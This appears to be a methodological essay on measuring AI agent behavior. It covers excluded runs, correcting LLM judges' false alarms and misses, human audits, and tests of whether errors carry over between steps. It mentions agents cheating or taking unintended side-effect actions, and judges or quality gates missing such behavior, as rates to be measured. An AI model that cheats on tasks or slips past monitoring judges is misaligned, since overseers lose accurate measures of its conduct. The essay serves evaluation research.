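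Kwa and colleagues dropped the failed human runs because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the expertise or perhaps got bored, and the payment scheme rewarded giving up early to move on to an easier task. With the failures included, the team calculated a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although people were paid for up to eight hours per task. The team considers that figure artificially low.

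*Survival analysis* is a middle course that treats a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. METR (2026) confirms in a note on the limitations of time horizons that this would lengthen the measured times. The method assumes that people who gave up at six hours would otherwise have taken as long as those who were still working then. If people quit because they were struggling, the estimate would still be too short.

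Another error, noise in the measured human times, has the opposite effect and can make time horizons too long. In an analysis of its modeling choices, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest measured times are probably overestimates, for the same reason that the highest of 50 cheating rates is. Correcting for this might lower the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. So it is unclear whether the published horizons are too short or too long overall.

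In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, and revised the human time estimates for 26 tasks, but kept the exclusion. METR still bases most task lengths on the times of successful runs alone, according to its page on the current method, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

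### Remedies

The best remedy is to count every run that started. In the opening example, the evaluator would report that the agent misbehaved within the time limit in 8% of runs, or 11% if 3 of the unfinished runs contain misbehavior. This assumes the evaluator wants to measure the rate of misbehavior within the time limit, as they would if the agent faced the same limit in use.

Counting a crash on the evaluator's own server as good behavior makes less sense. The evaluator can restart the run, as METR does when its infrastructure fails, but this assumes that the crash had nothing to do with what the agent was doing. If misbehavior makes a crash more likely, restarting until a run finishes will undercount misbehavior.

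When missing runs can't be recovered, the evaluator can report bounds such as 8% to 28%. These require no assumptions about the missing runs, so they are often wide, but if only 2 of 100 runs are missing, they are 2 points apart. They can also prevent a false comparison. For the model on the unreliable server, the bounds are 8% and 48%, and the other model's 20% falls well within them.

Weighting gives a single number but requires a stronger assumption. The unreliable server let through a fifth of the long runs, so each of those counts five times. The estimate is then (5 + 3×5)/(50 + 10×5), or 20%, which is correct because, among long runs, crashes were unrelated to misbehavior. If misbehaving long runs were more likely to crash than other long runs, the estimate would still be too low, and we couldn't tell from the remaining data. Weighting also fails if some kind of run never survives,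 because there are no runs of that kind to weight.

Evaluators should also write down their exclusion rules before anyone scores a transcript. If they can decide on each of the five exclusions in the table after seeing the labels, they can choose from 32 sets of runs. Fixing the rules in advance prevents this, but the resulting rate is unbiased only if the rules are unrelated to the behavior. In the opening example, a rule to drop timed-out runs would still give 10%, even if the evaluator wrote it before scoring. The person who applies the rules should not know how the judge labeled each run, and the evaluator should publish the number of runs excluded from each model for each reason.

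## Correcting for mistakes by the judge

After an evaluator decides which runs count, a judge labels them. Any judge misses some misbehavior and raises some false alarms. *Sensitivity* is the share of misbehaving runs that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean runs it leaves unflagged. The share of flagged runs is a biased estimate of how often the agent misbehaves, unless the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

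### Why false alarms dominate when a behavior is rare

Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of .80 and a specificity of .97. The judge flags 8 of the 10 cheating runs and about 30 of the 990 clean ones. The flagged rate is 3.8%, nearly four times the true rate, and about four in five flags are false. Even an agent that never cheated would have a flagged rate of 3%. When a behavior is common enough, missed cases outnumber false alarms and the flagged rate is too low. With this judge, that happens when the true rate is above about 13%.

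*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared model judges with experts who had labeled 1,302 transcripts of agents using websites. In one setup, a GPT-4o mini judge caught 70.8% of the cases where an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, but only 7.2% of its flags were correct.

The rarity of side effects is only part of the explanation. The published percentages are consistent with about 72 real cases among the 1,106 transcripts in the test set, which means the judge must have flagged roughly 700 transcripts. If it had flagged transcripts at random, about 6.5% of its flags would have been correct.

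### The correction

Flags come from misbehaving runs that the judge catches and from clean runs on which it raises a false alarm:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. If the judge above flags 6% of runs, the corrected estimate is (.06 + .97 − 1)/(.80 + .97 − 1) = .03/.77, or about 3.9%.

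The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the behavior. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. The side-effect judge's *J* was only about .07, so no correction could have made its labels very useful.

### Uncertainty in the judge's error rates

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a collection of transcripts that people have also labeled. This adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Let *f* be the flagged rate among *n* runs, *θ* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. If the calibration set contains *m*₁ misbehaving runs and *m*₀ clean ones, the squared standard error is approximately

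[*f*(1−*f*)/*n* + (1−*θ*)² *t*(1−*t*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *s*(1−*s*)/*m*₁] / *J*².

Suppose the judge flagged 60 of 1,000 runs. In the calibration set, it flagged 40 of 50 cheating runs and 6 of 200 clean runs.

| Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Flagged rate, uncorrected | 4.5% to 7.5% |
| Corrected rate, treating the error rates as exact | 2.0% to 5.8% |
| Corrected rate, allowing for uncertainty in the error rates | 0.3% to 7.5% |

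The uncorrected interval is the narrowest but excludes the corrected estimate of 3.9%. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which changes the last interval to 0–7.4%.

About 70% of the variance in this example comes from the specificity, because nearly all runs are clean. The evaluator would therefore do best to label about ten clean runs for every cheating one. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten runs of each kind, and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two.

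Even if a judge raises no false alarms on 100 clean runs, the accuracy of its flags remains very uncertain. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct transcripts of a customer-support agent. A model told to check every step raised no false alarms on 100 clean transcripts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs contained faults, the share of its flags that were correct could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

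A judge's high sensitivity is also uninformative without its false-alarm rate. When Mohammadi gave the same model only the user's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of faults across four types. The model could not have detected these faults, because none of them changed the reply. It flagged the original clean runs just as often.

### Error rates that vary with the transcript

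Judge errors can also create a difference between two identical models. Suppose both misbehave in 5% of runs, but one writes short transcripts and the other long ones. The judge catches 90% of the misbehavior in both, but raises false alarms on 2% of clean short transcripts and 6% of clean long ones. The flagged rates are

- short transcripts: .05 × .90 + .95 × .02 = 6.4%
- long transcripts: .05 × .90 + .95 × .06 = 10.2%

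With 1,000 runs of each model, this difference would typically have a p-value of about .002.

Correcting both models with the same error rates widens the false gap between them. If half of the clean calibration transcripts are short and half are long, the judge's average specificity is .96, and the corrected rates are 2.8% and 7.2%. The gap grows from 3.8 to 4.4 points because the correction divides the gap by a *J* of .86. If the evaluator measures the error rates separately for each model, both corrected rates are 5%.

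Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derived a formula for this error. If the judge has sensitivity *s*₀ and specificity *t*₀ on the calibration set, but *s* and *t* on a new agent's transcripts, the corrected rate is off by

[*θ*(*s* − *s*₀) + (1 − *θ*)(*t*₀ − *t*)] / (*s*₀ + *t*₀ − 1)

in large samples, where *θ* is the agent's true rate. For the model with long transcripts, this is .95 × .02/.86, or +2.2 points. When a behavior is rare, 1 − *θ* is close to 1, so a change in specificity matters far more than an equal change in sensitivity.

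A judge's error rates carry over from one agent to another if the judge is equally accurate on all kinds of transcript. If its accuracy varies, they still carry over when the new agent's clean runs have the same mix of lengths, tasks and other relevant features as the clean runs in the calibration set, and the same is true of the misbehaving runs. Otherwise the corrected rate is right only if the errors cancel. Two agents swap places in a ranking if the errors shift their corrected rates in the worse agent's favor by more than the true difference between them.

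Hiding the agents' names from the judge does not prevent this, because the transcripts themselves differ. Taking a majority vote over several calls to the same judge may not help either. If the judge is usually wrong about some kind of transcript, the vote will be wrong even more often.

### How much transcript length matters in practice

Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of the AgentRewardBench data. In that analysis, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third, which included runs that had reached a limit. When the analysts used error rates from the calibration set to correct the success rate of an agent outside it, the corrected rates were off by −18.6 to +9.7 percentage points.

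The drop in sensitivity is large, but length may not have caused it. Long runs probably come from harder tasks, where success may be less clear-cut.

Direct tests of length bias are small. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) padded good answers with repeated sentences and asked a small Qwen model which version was better. The model chose the padded version in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. The test used single answers rather than agent transcripts, so it is only weak evidence about agent evaluations.

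Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which correcting two models' scores with the same error rates made a wrong comparison worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's *J* was .09 on Gemma's answers and .38 on Qwen's.

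Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference. A difference clearly above or below zero is a good reason not to share error rates, but a difference near zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

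Judge errors don't always change a ranking. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, found the same ranking with three judges and with human labels on 400 items. However, only two of its seven scoring functions used a judge, which limited how much the judge's errors could affect the ranking.

### Reviewing only the flagged transcripts

Because human review is slow, evaluators may have people check only what the judge has flagged. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) did this for a dataset of judges' comments on agent transcripts, each of which took 20 to 30 minutes to review. The reviewers agreed with the strongest judge on where an error was in about 88% of cases. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that their design favors *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, over *sensitivity*, the share of errors that are flagged. A judge could have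 the same precision while catching only a tenth of all errors.

In the worst case, there are no flags to review. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer found 23 distinct defects in them. The gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and ignored the judge's quality scores. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed every one. The correction formula can't fix this, because a flagged rate of zero always gives an estimate of zero or less.

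Reviewers can correct for cheating that the judge misses by also checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, choosing each with a known probability. Suppose a judge flags 60 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers confirm cheating in 31 of them. The agent then cheated in at least 3.1% of runs, but the true rate could be much higher because no one has reviewed the other 940.

The evaluator then gives each unflagged transcript a 1 in 5 chance of review. This selects 188 transcripts, and reviewers find cheating in 2. Each of these 2 cases represents 5 unflagged cheating runs, so the estimate is 31 + 10 = 41 cheating runs, or 4.1%. The 95% Wilson interval for the unflagged runs gives an overall rate of between about 3.4% and 6.7%. The audit also gives a rough estimate of the judge's sensitivity, 31/41 or 76%.

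The probability of review can differ between transcripts as long as the evaluator knows it for each one. If long transcripts have a 1 in 2 chance of review and short ones 1 in 10, each case found in a long transcript counts as 2 and each case found in a short one counts as 10. But if reviewers pick unflagged transcripts because they look suspicious, the evaluator doesn't know how likely each transcript was to be picked and can't correctly weight the cases they find.

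### What the audit procedure requires

Ameur and colleagues recommend this kind of audit whenever an evaluator can afford some human labels. Their procedure has five main requirements:

1. The evaluator fixes the set of tasks that the results are meant to describe and keeps each agent unchanged during the evaluation.
2. Each transcript has a known probability of human review, above a set minimum, and the draws are independent.
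3. A random pilot shows where the judge's labels are least reliable, and a second wave samples those transcripts more heavily.
4. Any statistical model that predicts a transcript's human label must not use that label in making the prediction.
5. If the evaluator checks results along the way, the confidence intervals must allow for repeated checking. In a simulation with a check after every run, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 54% of evaluations.

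The main alternative is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each type of transcript, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 types, based on length, task and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the new agent's runs belonged to types with enough labeled examples, and the corrected rates were off by an average of 19 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 8 points. Reviewing a random 12% of the agent's own runs reduced the average error to about 2 points.

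In another simulation, with four agents, carrying over one pair of error rates never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, while the audited estimates had almost no bias. The data were partly synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues have not yet tried the procedure with live judges. However, random sampling is what keeps the audit unbiased, so I expect this result to hold in real evaluations if the human labels are reliable.

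That condition is not easy to meet. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and only 8 conversations were on both lists. Most of the disagreements were over real defects that one person had missed.

An evaluator with neither an audit nor suitable calibration data can report bounds, as they would for missing runs. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, the calibration data covered 80% of an agent's runs, so the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%.

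### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the judge's average error. Suppose a judge checks 10,000 runs for cheating and people check a random 500 of them. In that sample, the judge flags 7% and people flag 5%, so the judge's rate is 2 points too high. The judge flags 6% of the other 9,500 runs, so the corrected estimate is 6% minus 2 points, or 4%. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, because on average the judge's error in a random sample equals its error in the other runs.

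A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge's labels count:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones. For a judge with sensitivity .80 and specificity .97 and a true rate of 3.9%, the best value is about .49, which gives an estimate of 4.5%.

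The next table compares the standard errors for this judge, with 500 human labels in each row. The evaluator labels a random sample in every row except the last.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.87 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 1.12 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | 0.88 points |
| PPI++, best *λ* | 0.68 points |
| Human labels on 130 flagged and 370 unflagged runs, weighted | 0.53 points |

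Two of the methods that use the judge are no better than ignoring it. PPI++ is as precise as an estimate from about 800 human labels alone. With a better judge (sensitivity .95, specificity .995), it would be as precise as an estimate from about 2,400.

The method in the last row improves on PPI++ by choosing more carefully which runs people label. About half of the flagged runs involve cheating, compared with fewer than 1% of the unflagged ones, so each human label on a flagged run resolves more uncertainty. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) similarly recommends collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly, and shows how to calculate how many are needed for a given statistical power.

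According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), researchers including Boyeau and colleagues (2025) have combined judge labels with human feedback using prediction-powered methods. Most versions assume that earlier results do not affect which items people label next. The 2026 paper extends these methods to rankings in which earlier votes influence which two models people compare next.

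Researchers disagree about whether to use prediction-powered inference or the older correction for sensitivity and specificity, largely because they make different assumptions about the human labels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that humans label a random sample of the runs under evaluation, and prove that prediction-powered inference then has lower variance than the correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues consider labels collected elsewhere, on runs where misbehavior may be more or less common. This difference biases prediction-powered inference but not the correction, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets of runs. They often aren't, so it is safer to label a random sample of each agent's own runs.

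When the judge is weak, direct human labeling is as good as correcting the judge's labels, or better. For a behavior that occurs in 5% of runs, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about .96 on both before the older correction beats the same number of direct human labels, even with unlimited judge labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough to beat human labeling, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. PPI++ with the best *λ* avoids this disadvantage in large samples because it relies almost entirely on the human labels when the judge is poor.

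Very rare behaviors are hard to measure with any method. If an agent cheats once in 1,000 runs, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no cheating at all. Reviewing more of the flagged runs helps if the judge catches most cases, but the number of missed cases stays uncertain. If reviewers find no cheating in 370 unflagged runs, the rate among all unflagged runs could still be as high as about 0.8%, eight times the agent's true rate.

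## Testing whether success or failure carries over between steps

Even if the judge labels every step correctly, an evaluator can misread the order of successes and failures. *Momentum* means that an agent does better after a success than it otherwise would. In an *error spiral*, one mistake makes the next more likely. *Self-recovery* means that an agent gets past its own errors without help, and some researchers add that each recovery makes the next one easier. Momentum, error spirals and easier recovery are forms of *carry-over*, in which the outcome of one step changes the chance of success at a later one.

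An agent with no carry-over can appear to have it in either direction, depending on how the evaluator averages the steps.

### False recovery and false momentum

Suppose an agent with no memory works through runs of ten steps and succeeds at each step with probability .8. For each run, an evaluator calculates the success rate on steps right after a failure and on steps right after a success, then averages each rate over thousands of runs. The averages are about .86 after a failure and .78 after a success. This gap comes entirely from streak selection bias, which is large because the runs are short, but it could be mistaken for the agent improving after failures.

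The 8-point gap understates the bias within a run. About 13% of runs have no failure in the first nine steps, so they have no success rate after a failure, but they still raise the average success rate after a success. Among runs that have both rates, the rate after a success is on average 11 points lower than the rate after a failure.

If the evaluator pools the steps of all runs before calculating the rates, both rates are .80. But pooling creates false momentum when tasks differ in difficulty, just as it created a false hot hand when shooters differed in skill. Suppose a memoryless agent succeeds at 90% of steps on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, and the evaluator pools 1,000 steps from each kind of task.

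| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps after a success | 810 of 900 succeed | 90 of 300 succeed | 900/1,200 = .75 |
| Steps after a failure | 90 of 100 succeed | 210 of 700 succeed | 300/800 = .375 |

The pooled rates suggest strong momentum, although a success makes no difference within either kind of task.

If *B* is the variance of success rates between tasks and *p̄* is the overall success rate, the false gap is *B*/[*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)]. In the example, the gap is .09/.24 = .375, or 37.5 points. Tasks with success rates of .9 and .7 would produce a gap of only 6 points, so false momentum is mainly a problem in evaluations that mix very easy and very hard tasks.

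### Why a separate level for each run brings the first bias back

An evaluator who notices the mix of tasks may try a regression that predicts each step's outcome from the previous one and gives each run its own base level. Comparing each run with its own average removes the false momentum but brings back streak selection bias.

This happens because the evaluator estimates a run's level from the same few steps being tested. Suppose a run has eight successes in ten steps. The other nine steps contain seven successes (78%) if we set aside a success, and eight (89%) if we set aside a failure. Even if the order is random, results after a success therefore tend to be worse, relative to the run's average, than results after a failure.

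Economists call this *Nickell bias*, after Stephen Nickell, who analyzed it in 1981. Let *ρ* be the true carry-over, meaning the chance of success after a success minus the chance after a failure, and let *T* be the number of steps per run. With many runs, the bias in the estimate of *ρ* is roughly

−(1 + *ρ*)/(*T* − 1).

When there is no carry-over, the estimated carry-over averages −11 points for runs of 10 steps, −5 for 20 steps and −1 for 100. This bias can also hide real carry-over. In 10-step runs, a true carry-over of 12.5 points would produce an estimate of about zero. Longer runs reduce the bias, but adding more runs of the same length does not. A logistic regression with a separate intercept for each run has a similar problem.

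### Shuffling within each run

The permutation test from the basketball research, applied to runs instead of players, avoids both errors. The evaluator totals a statistic over all runs, then repeatedly shuffles the outcomes within each run and compares the original total with the shuffled totals.

A simple statistic is the number of times a run switches between success and failure. Momentum and error spirals lead to fewer switches than chance would, and recovery right after a failure leads to more. The evaluator should choose the statistic before looking at the data. A run with no failures looks the same in any order, so it adds no evidence.

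The shuffles also help estimate the size of the carry-over. Ritzwoller and Romano recommend subtracting the average shuffled statistic from the real one, which gives an unbiased estimate if there is no carry-over. For the success rate after a success minus the rate after a failure, this means adding 1/(*n* − 1) to the difference in each run of *n* steps. If there is carry-over, the corrected estimate is still slightly too small in short runs. With ten steps, a true carry-over of 20 points would come out at about 17 or 18.

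### How many short runs a test needs

A single short run provides almost no evidence about carry-over. If a run has three failures in ten steps, there are 120 possible orders, and the failures are consecutive in only eight of them, so even this most extreme result has a p-value of 8/120, or .067. If two such runs both had consecutive failures, the combined p-value would be (8/120)², or .004, so the evaluator should combine runs instead of testing them one by one.

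For an agent that succeeds at 80% of steps, the switch count needs about the following numbers of runs for an 80% chance of detecting carry-over at the 5% significance level.

| True carry-over | Runs of 10 steps | Runs of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 500 | 200 |
| 10 points | 130 | 50 |
| 20 points | 35 | 13 |

The test is much weaker for longer streaks. At a 50% success rate, the estimated difference between success rates after three successes and after three failures has four times the variance of the difference after one success and after one failure, according to Ritzwoller and Romano's formula for long sequences. At an 80% success rate, it has about 20 times the variance, because an agent that succeeds that often rarely fails three times in a row.

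*Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (Koning, 2023) offers another way to combine short sequences. An *e-value* measures evidence and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. For one run, it can be the probability of the observed order under a specific kind of carry-over, divided by its probability if all orders are equally likely. Koning's example is a player who makes the first three of six shots, misses the fourth, makes the fifth and misses the last. Testing for a modest boost after two hits in a row gives an e-value of 1.0095, which is almost no evidence.

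But e-values from independent runs can be multiplied, and a product of 20 counts as significant at the 5% level. If every run gave an e-value of 1.0095, it would take about 315 runs to reach 20. The evaluator can check the product after each run and stop as soon as it reaches 20, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. However, the evaluator has to specify the form and strength of the carry-over in advance, and this choice can greatly affect the result. In the Cornell basketball data, Koning found strong evidence against a boost after a single hit, but substantial evidence for a boost after two or three.

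### When the steps are not equally hard

Shuffling within runs assumes that, without carry-over, every step of a run would have the same chance of success. Agent tasks often violate this assumption. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of the first five steps and 65% of the last five, and no step affects another. The failures cluster near the end, so the runs contain fewer switches between success and failure than their shuffled versions. The difference is about as large as a true carry-over of 16 points would cause. With 50 runs, the test would usually produce a false positive for momentum.

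The rule for ending a run can also invalidate the test. If the software stops an agent after three failures in a row, every run it stops ends with three failures. Most shuffled orders of such a run could never have occurred, so the evaluator should not compare them with the real order.

If steps differ in difficulty, the evaluator can run the same task many times and compare the same step across runs. Suppose that in 100 runs of a task, step 5 succeeds 80 times and fails 20 times. If step 6 then succeeds in 56 of the 80 runs and 14 of the 20, its success rate is 70% in both groups, which shows no sign of carry-over. The comparison works even if step 6 is harder than step 5, because both rates are for step 6. The evaluator also avoids streak selection bias by choosing step 6 beforehand instead of searching each run for failures.

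One such comparison has a standard error of about 11 points. Averaging over the nine pairs of neighboring steps in a ten-step task reduces it to about 4 points, and adding more tasks reduces it further. To get a p-value, the evaluator can shuffle each step's outcomes across runs of the same task.

This method works best for tasks with a fixed list of subtasks, such as filling in ten forms. In open-ended work, step 6 of one run may have little in common with step 6 of another run of the same task. Runs can also differ in ways that affect many steps. If an agent starts with a bad plan in some runs, steps 5 and 6 will both fail more often in those runs, even though the failure at step 5 didn't cause the one at step 6.

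### Choosing the agent's history

To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, the experimenter has to decide which runs contain earlier errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and reports the new total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so any mistakes are in carrying out the task.

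The team first let seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, work normally. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. This alone is not evidence of an error spiral, because a model with a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would also make at least one error in 15 turns half the time.

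However, the accuracy of individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. If they required the total itself to be correct, a single mistake would make almost all later turns count as failures, and the scoring method would create an error spiral.

The fall had two possible explanations. Models may get worse as the conversation gets longer, whatever it contains, or they may make more mistakes because the conversation contains their own earlier mistakes, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, at an error rate they chose, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

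With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the team raised the error rate in the history. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy also fell as the error rate rose, so greater size did not remove self-conditioning.

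This design avoids both artifacts. The researchers assigned the errors, so unlike in pooled data, a history full of mistakes is not a sign of a harder task or a weaker model. They also chose in advance which turn to measure, so the outcomes could not influence that choice. All histories for turn 100 have about the same length, which matters because extra text can lower performance by itself. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which even added whitespace lowered performance, and its own experiments compare injected text with irrelevant text.

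The design is clean, but the results are less precise. The team used 100 runs for the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models and 20 to 50 for the largest ones. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 points with 100 runs and 7 to 11 points with 20 to 50, so the experiment can establish a large drop but not its exact size. Artificial mistakes may also affect a model differently from its own. If most totals in the history are wrong, the model might infer that the task isn't really addition. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that models continue the pattern they see, as they do when they learn from examples in a prompt.

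### Why reasoning models did not spiral

The effect disappeared when the team switched on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, in which the models work through the problem before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the error rate in earlier answers, even when all of them were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing a pattern. Or the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The team read some of the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

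The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps still made more mistakes after a history with errors, but those models lacked the reinforcement learning for reasoning, and their earlier reasoning also stayed in the conversation. The Qwen3 result is good evidence that self-conditioning isn't inevitable. However, many current agents reason before they act but keep a long record of earlier actions and results in context, so the result is only weak evidence that they are free of self-conditioning.

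The team also tried two remedies for models without a reasoning mode. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns improved its accuracy. This removes old errors but also shortens the conversation, and either change could explain the improvement. Dropping old turns is possible only because the task never requires anything older than the last total. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers had mixed results, partly because the checks used up the space available for the conversation.

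Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic tasks, using a published set of failed transcripts with notes on what went wrong. They estimate that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These shares are weak evidence of how often an error leads to repeated mistakes, because the set contains only failures. Suppose 100 runs contain an early error, 60 of them recover and succeed, and 19 of the 40 failures involve repeated mistakes. Repetition then occurs in 48% of the failures but follows only 19% of the early errors. Some agents may also have repeated a mistake simply because the task was too hard for them.

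### Errors that stay in the data

A mistake can also ruin later steps without making the agent more likely to make new mistakes, if the agent keeps using the wrong result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares runs of the same model on the same tasks with and without a wrong argument inserted into a tool call. Inserting the wrong argument raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 26).

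Of the 516 tasks that agents got right without the inserted error, they got 286, or 55.4%, wrong with it. Some of those tasks would probably have gone wrong on a second attempt even without the error, because the comparison includes only tasks on which the first attempt succeeded. Another 47 tasks went from wrong to right when the experimenters inserted an error, presumably by luck. The 22-point increase is a better estimate of the effect because it includes all tasks.

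In 157 of the 286 cases, the agent never repeated the tool call with the correct argument. In 152 of those, every argument the agent wrote itself was correct. More than half of the damage therefore came from agents failing to repair the inserted error, not from new mistakes in their own tool calls.

*MemDoctor* (2026) reports a similar effect for agents that keep notes. When researchers falsified a record in an agent's memory, its failure rate was 43 points higher than after a harmless edit. The difference was 68 points when nothing else in memory contained the right answer and 10 points when something did. An evaluator who finds that failures cluster should therefore check whether the later steps relied on an earlier wrong result. If they did, checking stored facts would probably help more than changing how the agent responds to its own mistakes.

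### Do agents learn from recovering?

The opposite claim is that dealing with one error helps an agent deal with the next. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,259 transcripts of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked the labels. The transcripts contained 1,403 marked errors, and the agents recovered from 725 (52%) before the run ended.

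To look for learning, the team paired errors from the same run in which the agent had recovered from the first error before the second began. The agent also recovered from the second error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs where the types differed. The paper concludes that recovering from an error by themselves helps agents recover from later errors of the same type.

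Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which is about seven standard errors when the pairs are treated as independent. One run can supply many pairs, so they aren't independent, but the dependence would have to be very strong to make the gap statistically insignificant.

Selection is a much more serious problem. Every pair starts with an error that the agent recovered from, so the pairs contain a disproportionate number of errors that are easy to recover from. A second error of the same type will tend to be easy as well, while a second error of a different type may not be. Suppose agents learn nothing, and they recover from half of the error types 84% of the time and from the other half 11% of the time. If all types are equally common, the recovery rate for a second error of a different type is the plain average, (.84 + .11)/2, or 47.5%. For a second error of the same type, it is

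(.84² + .11²)/(.84 + .11) = 76%.

Differences between error types could therefore produce both published figures without any learning, but only if those differences were very large. If the two recovery rates were 65% and 30%, the figure for pairs of the same type would be only 54%, and learning could account for much of the gap between that and the published figure.

Recovery rates in the study vary with the kind of work. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in a test that includes desktop programs, but from 32.8% in a web test, which also used a different model. When the team compared models only on tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Kimi K2.5's recovery rate fell from 60.9% to 52.7%. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that error types may differ in difficulty, but mainly to explain differences in recovery speed.

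Several other features of the design make the result hard to interpret:

- The team paired each recovery with every later error in the run. A run with five errors of one type, all followed by recovery, supplies ten pairs, while a run with two supplies only one.
- An agent that learned to avoid an error altogether would supply no pairs of the same type, so the comparison leaves out the most successful learners.
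- In pairs of the same type where the agent recovered twice, the second recovery took no more steps than the first 79.4% of the time. This figure includes ties, which are probably common because the typical recovery took only two or three steps. Even without learning, the share would be above 50%.

The study doesn't compare errors that follow an earlier recovery with errors that don't. The simplest comparison group would be the first error of each type in a run. If agents recover 76% of the time when they first type into the wrong field, a 76% recovery rate on later errors of that type is not evidence of learning. The comparison should also use the same model and program for both groups, and count each later error once.

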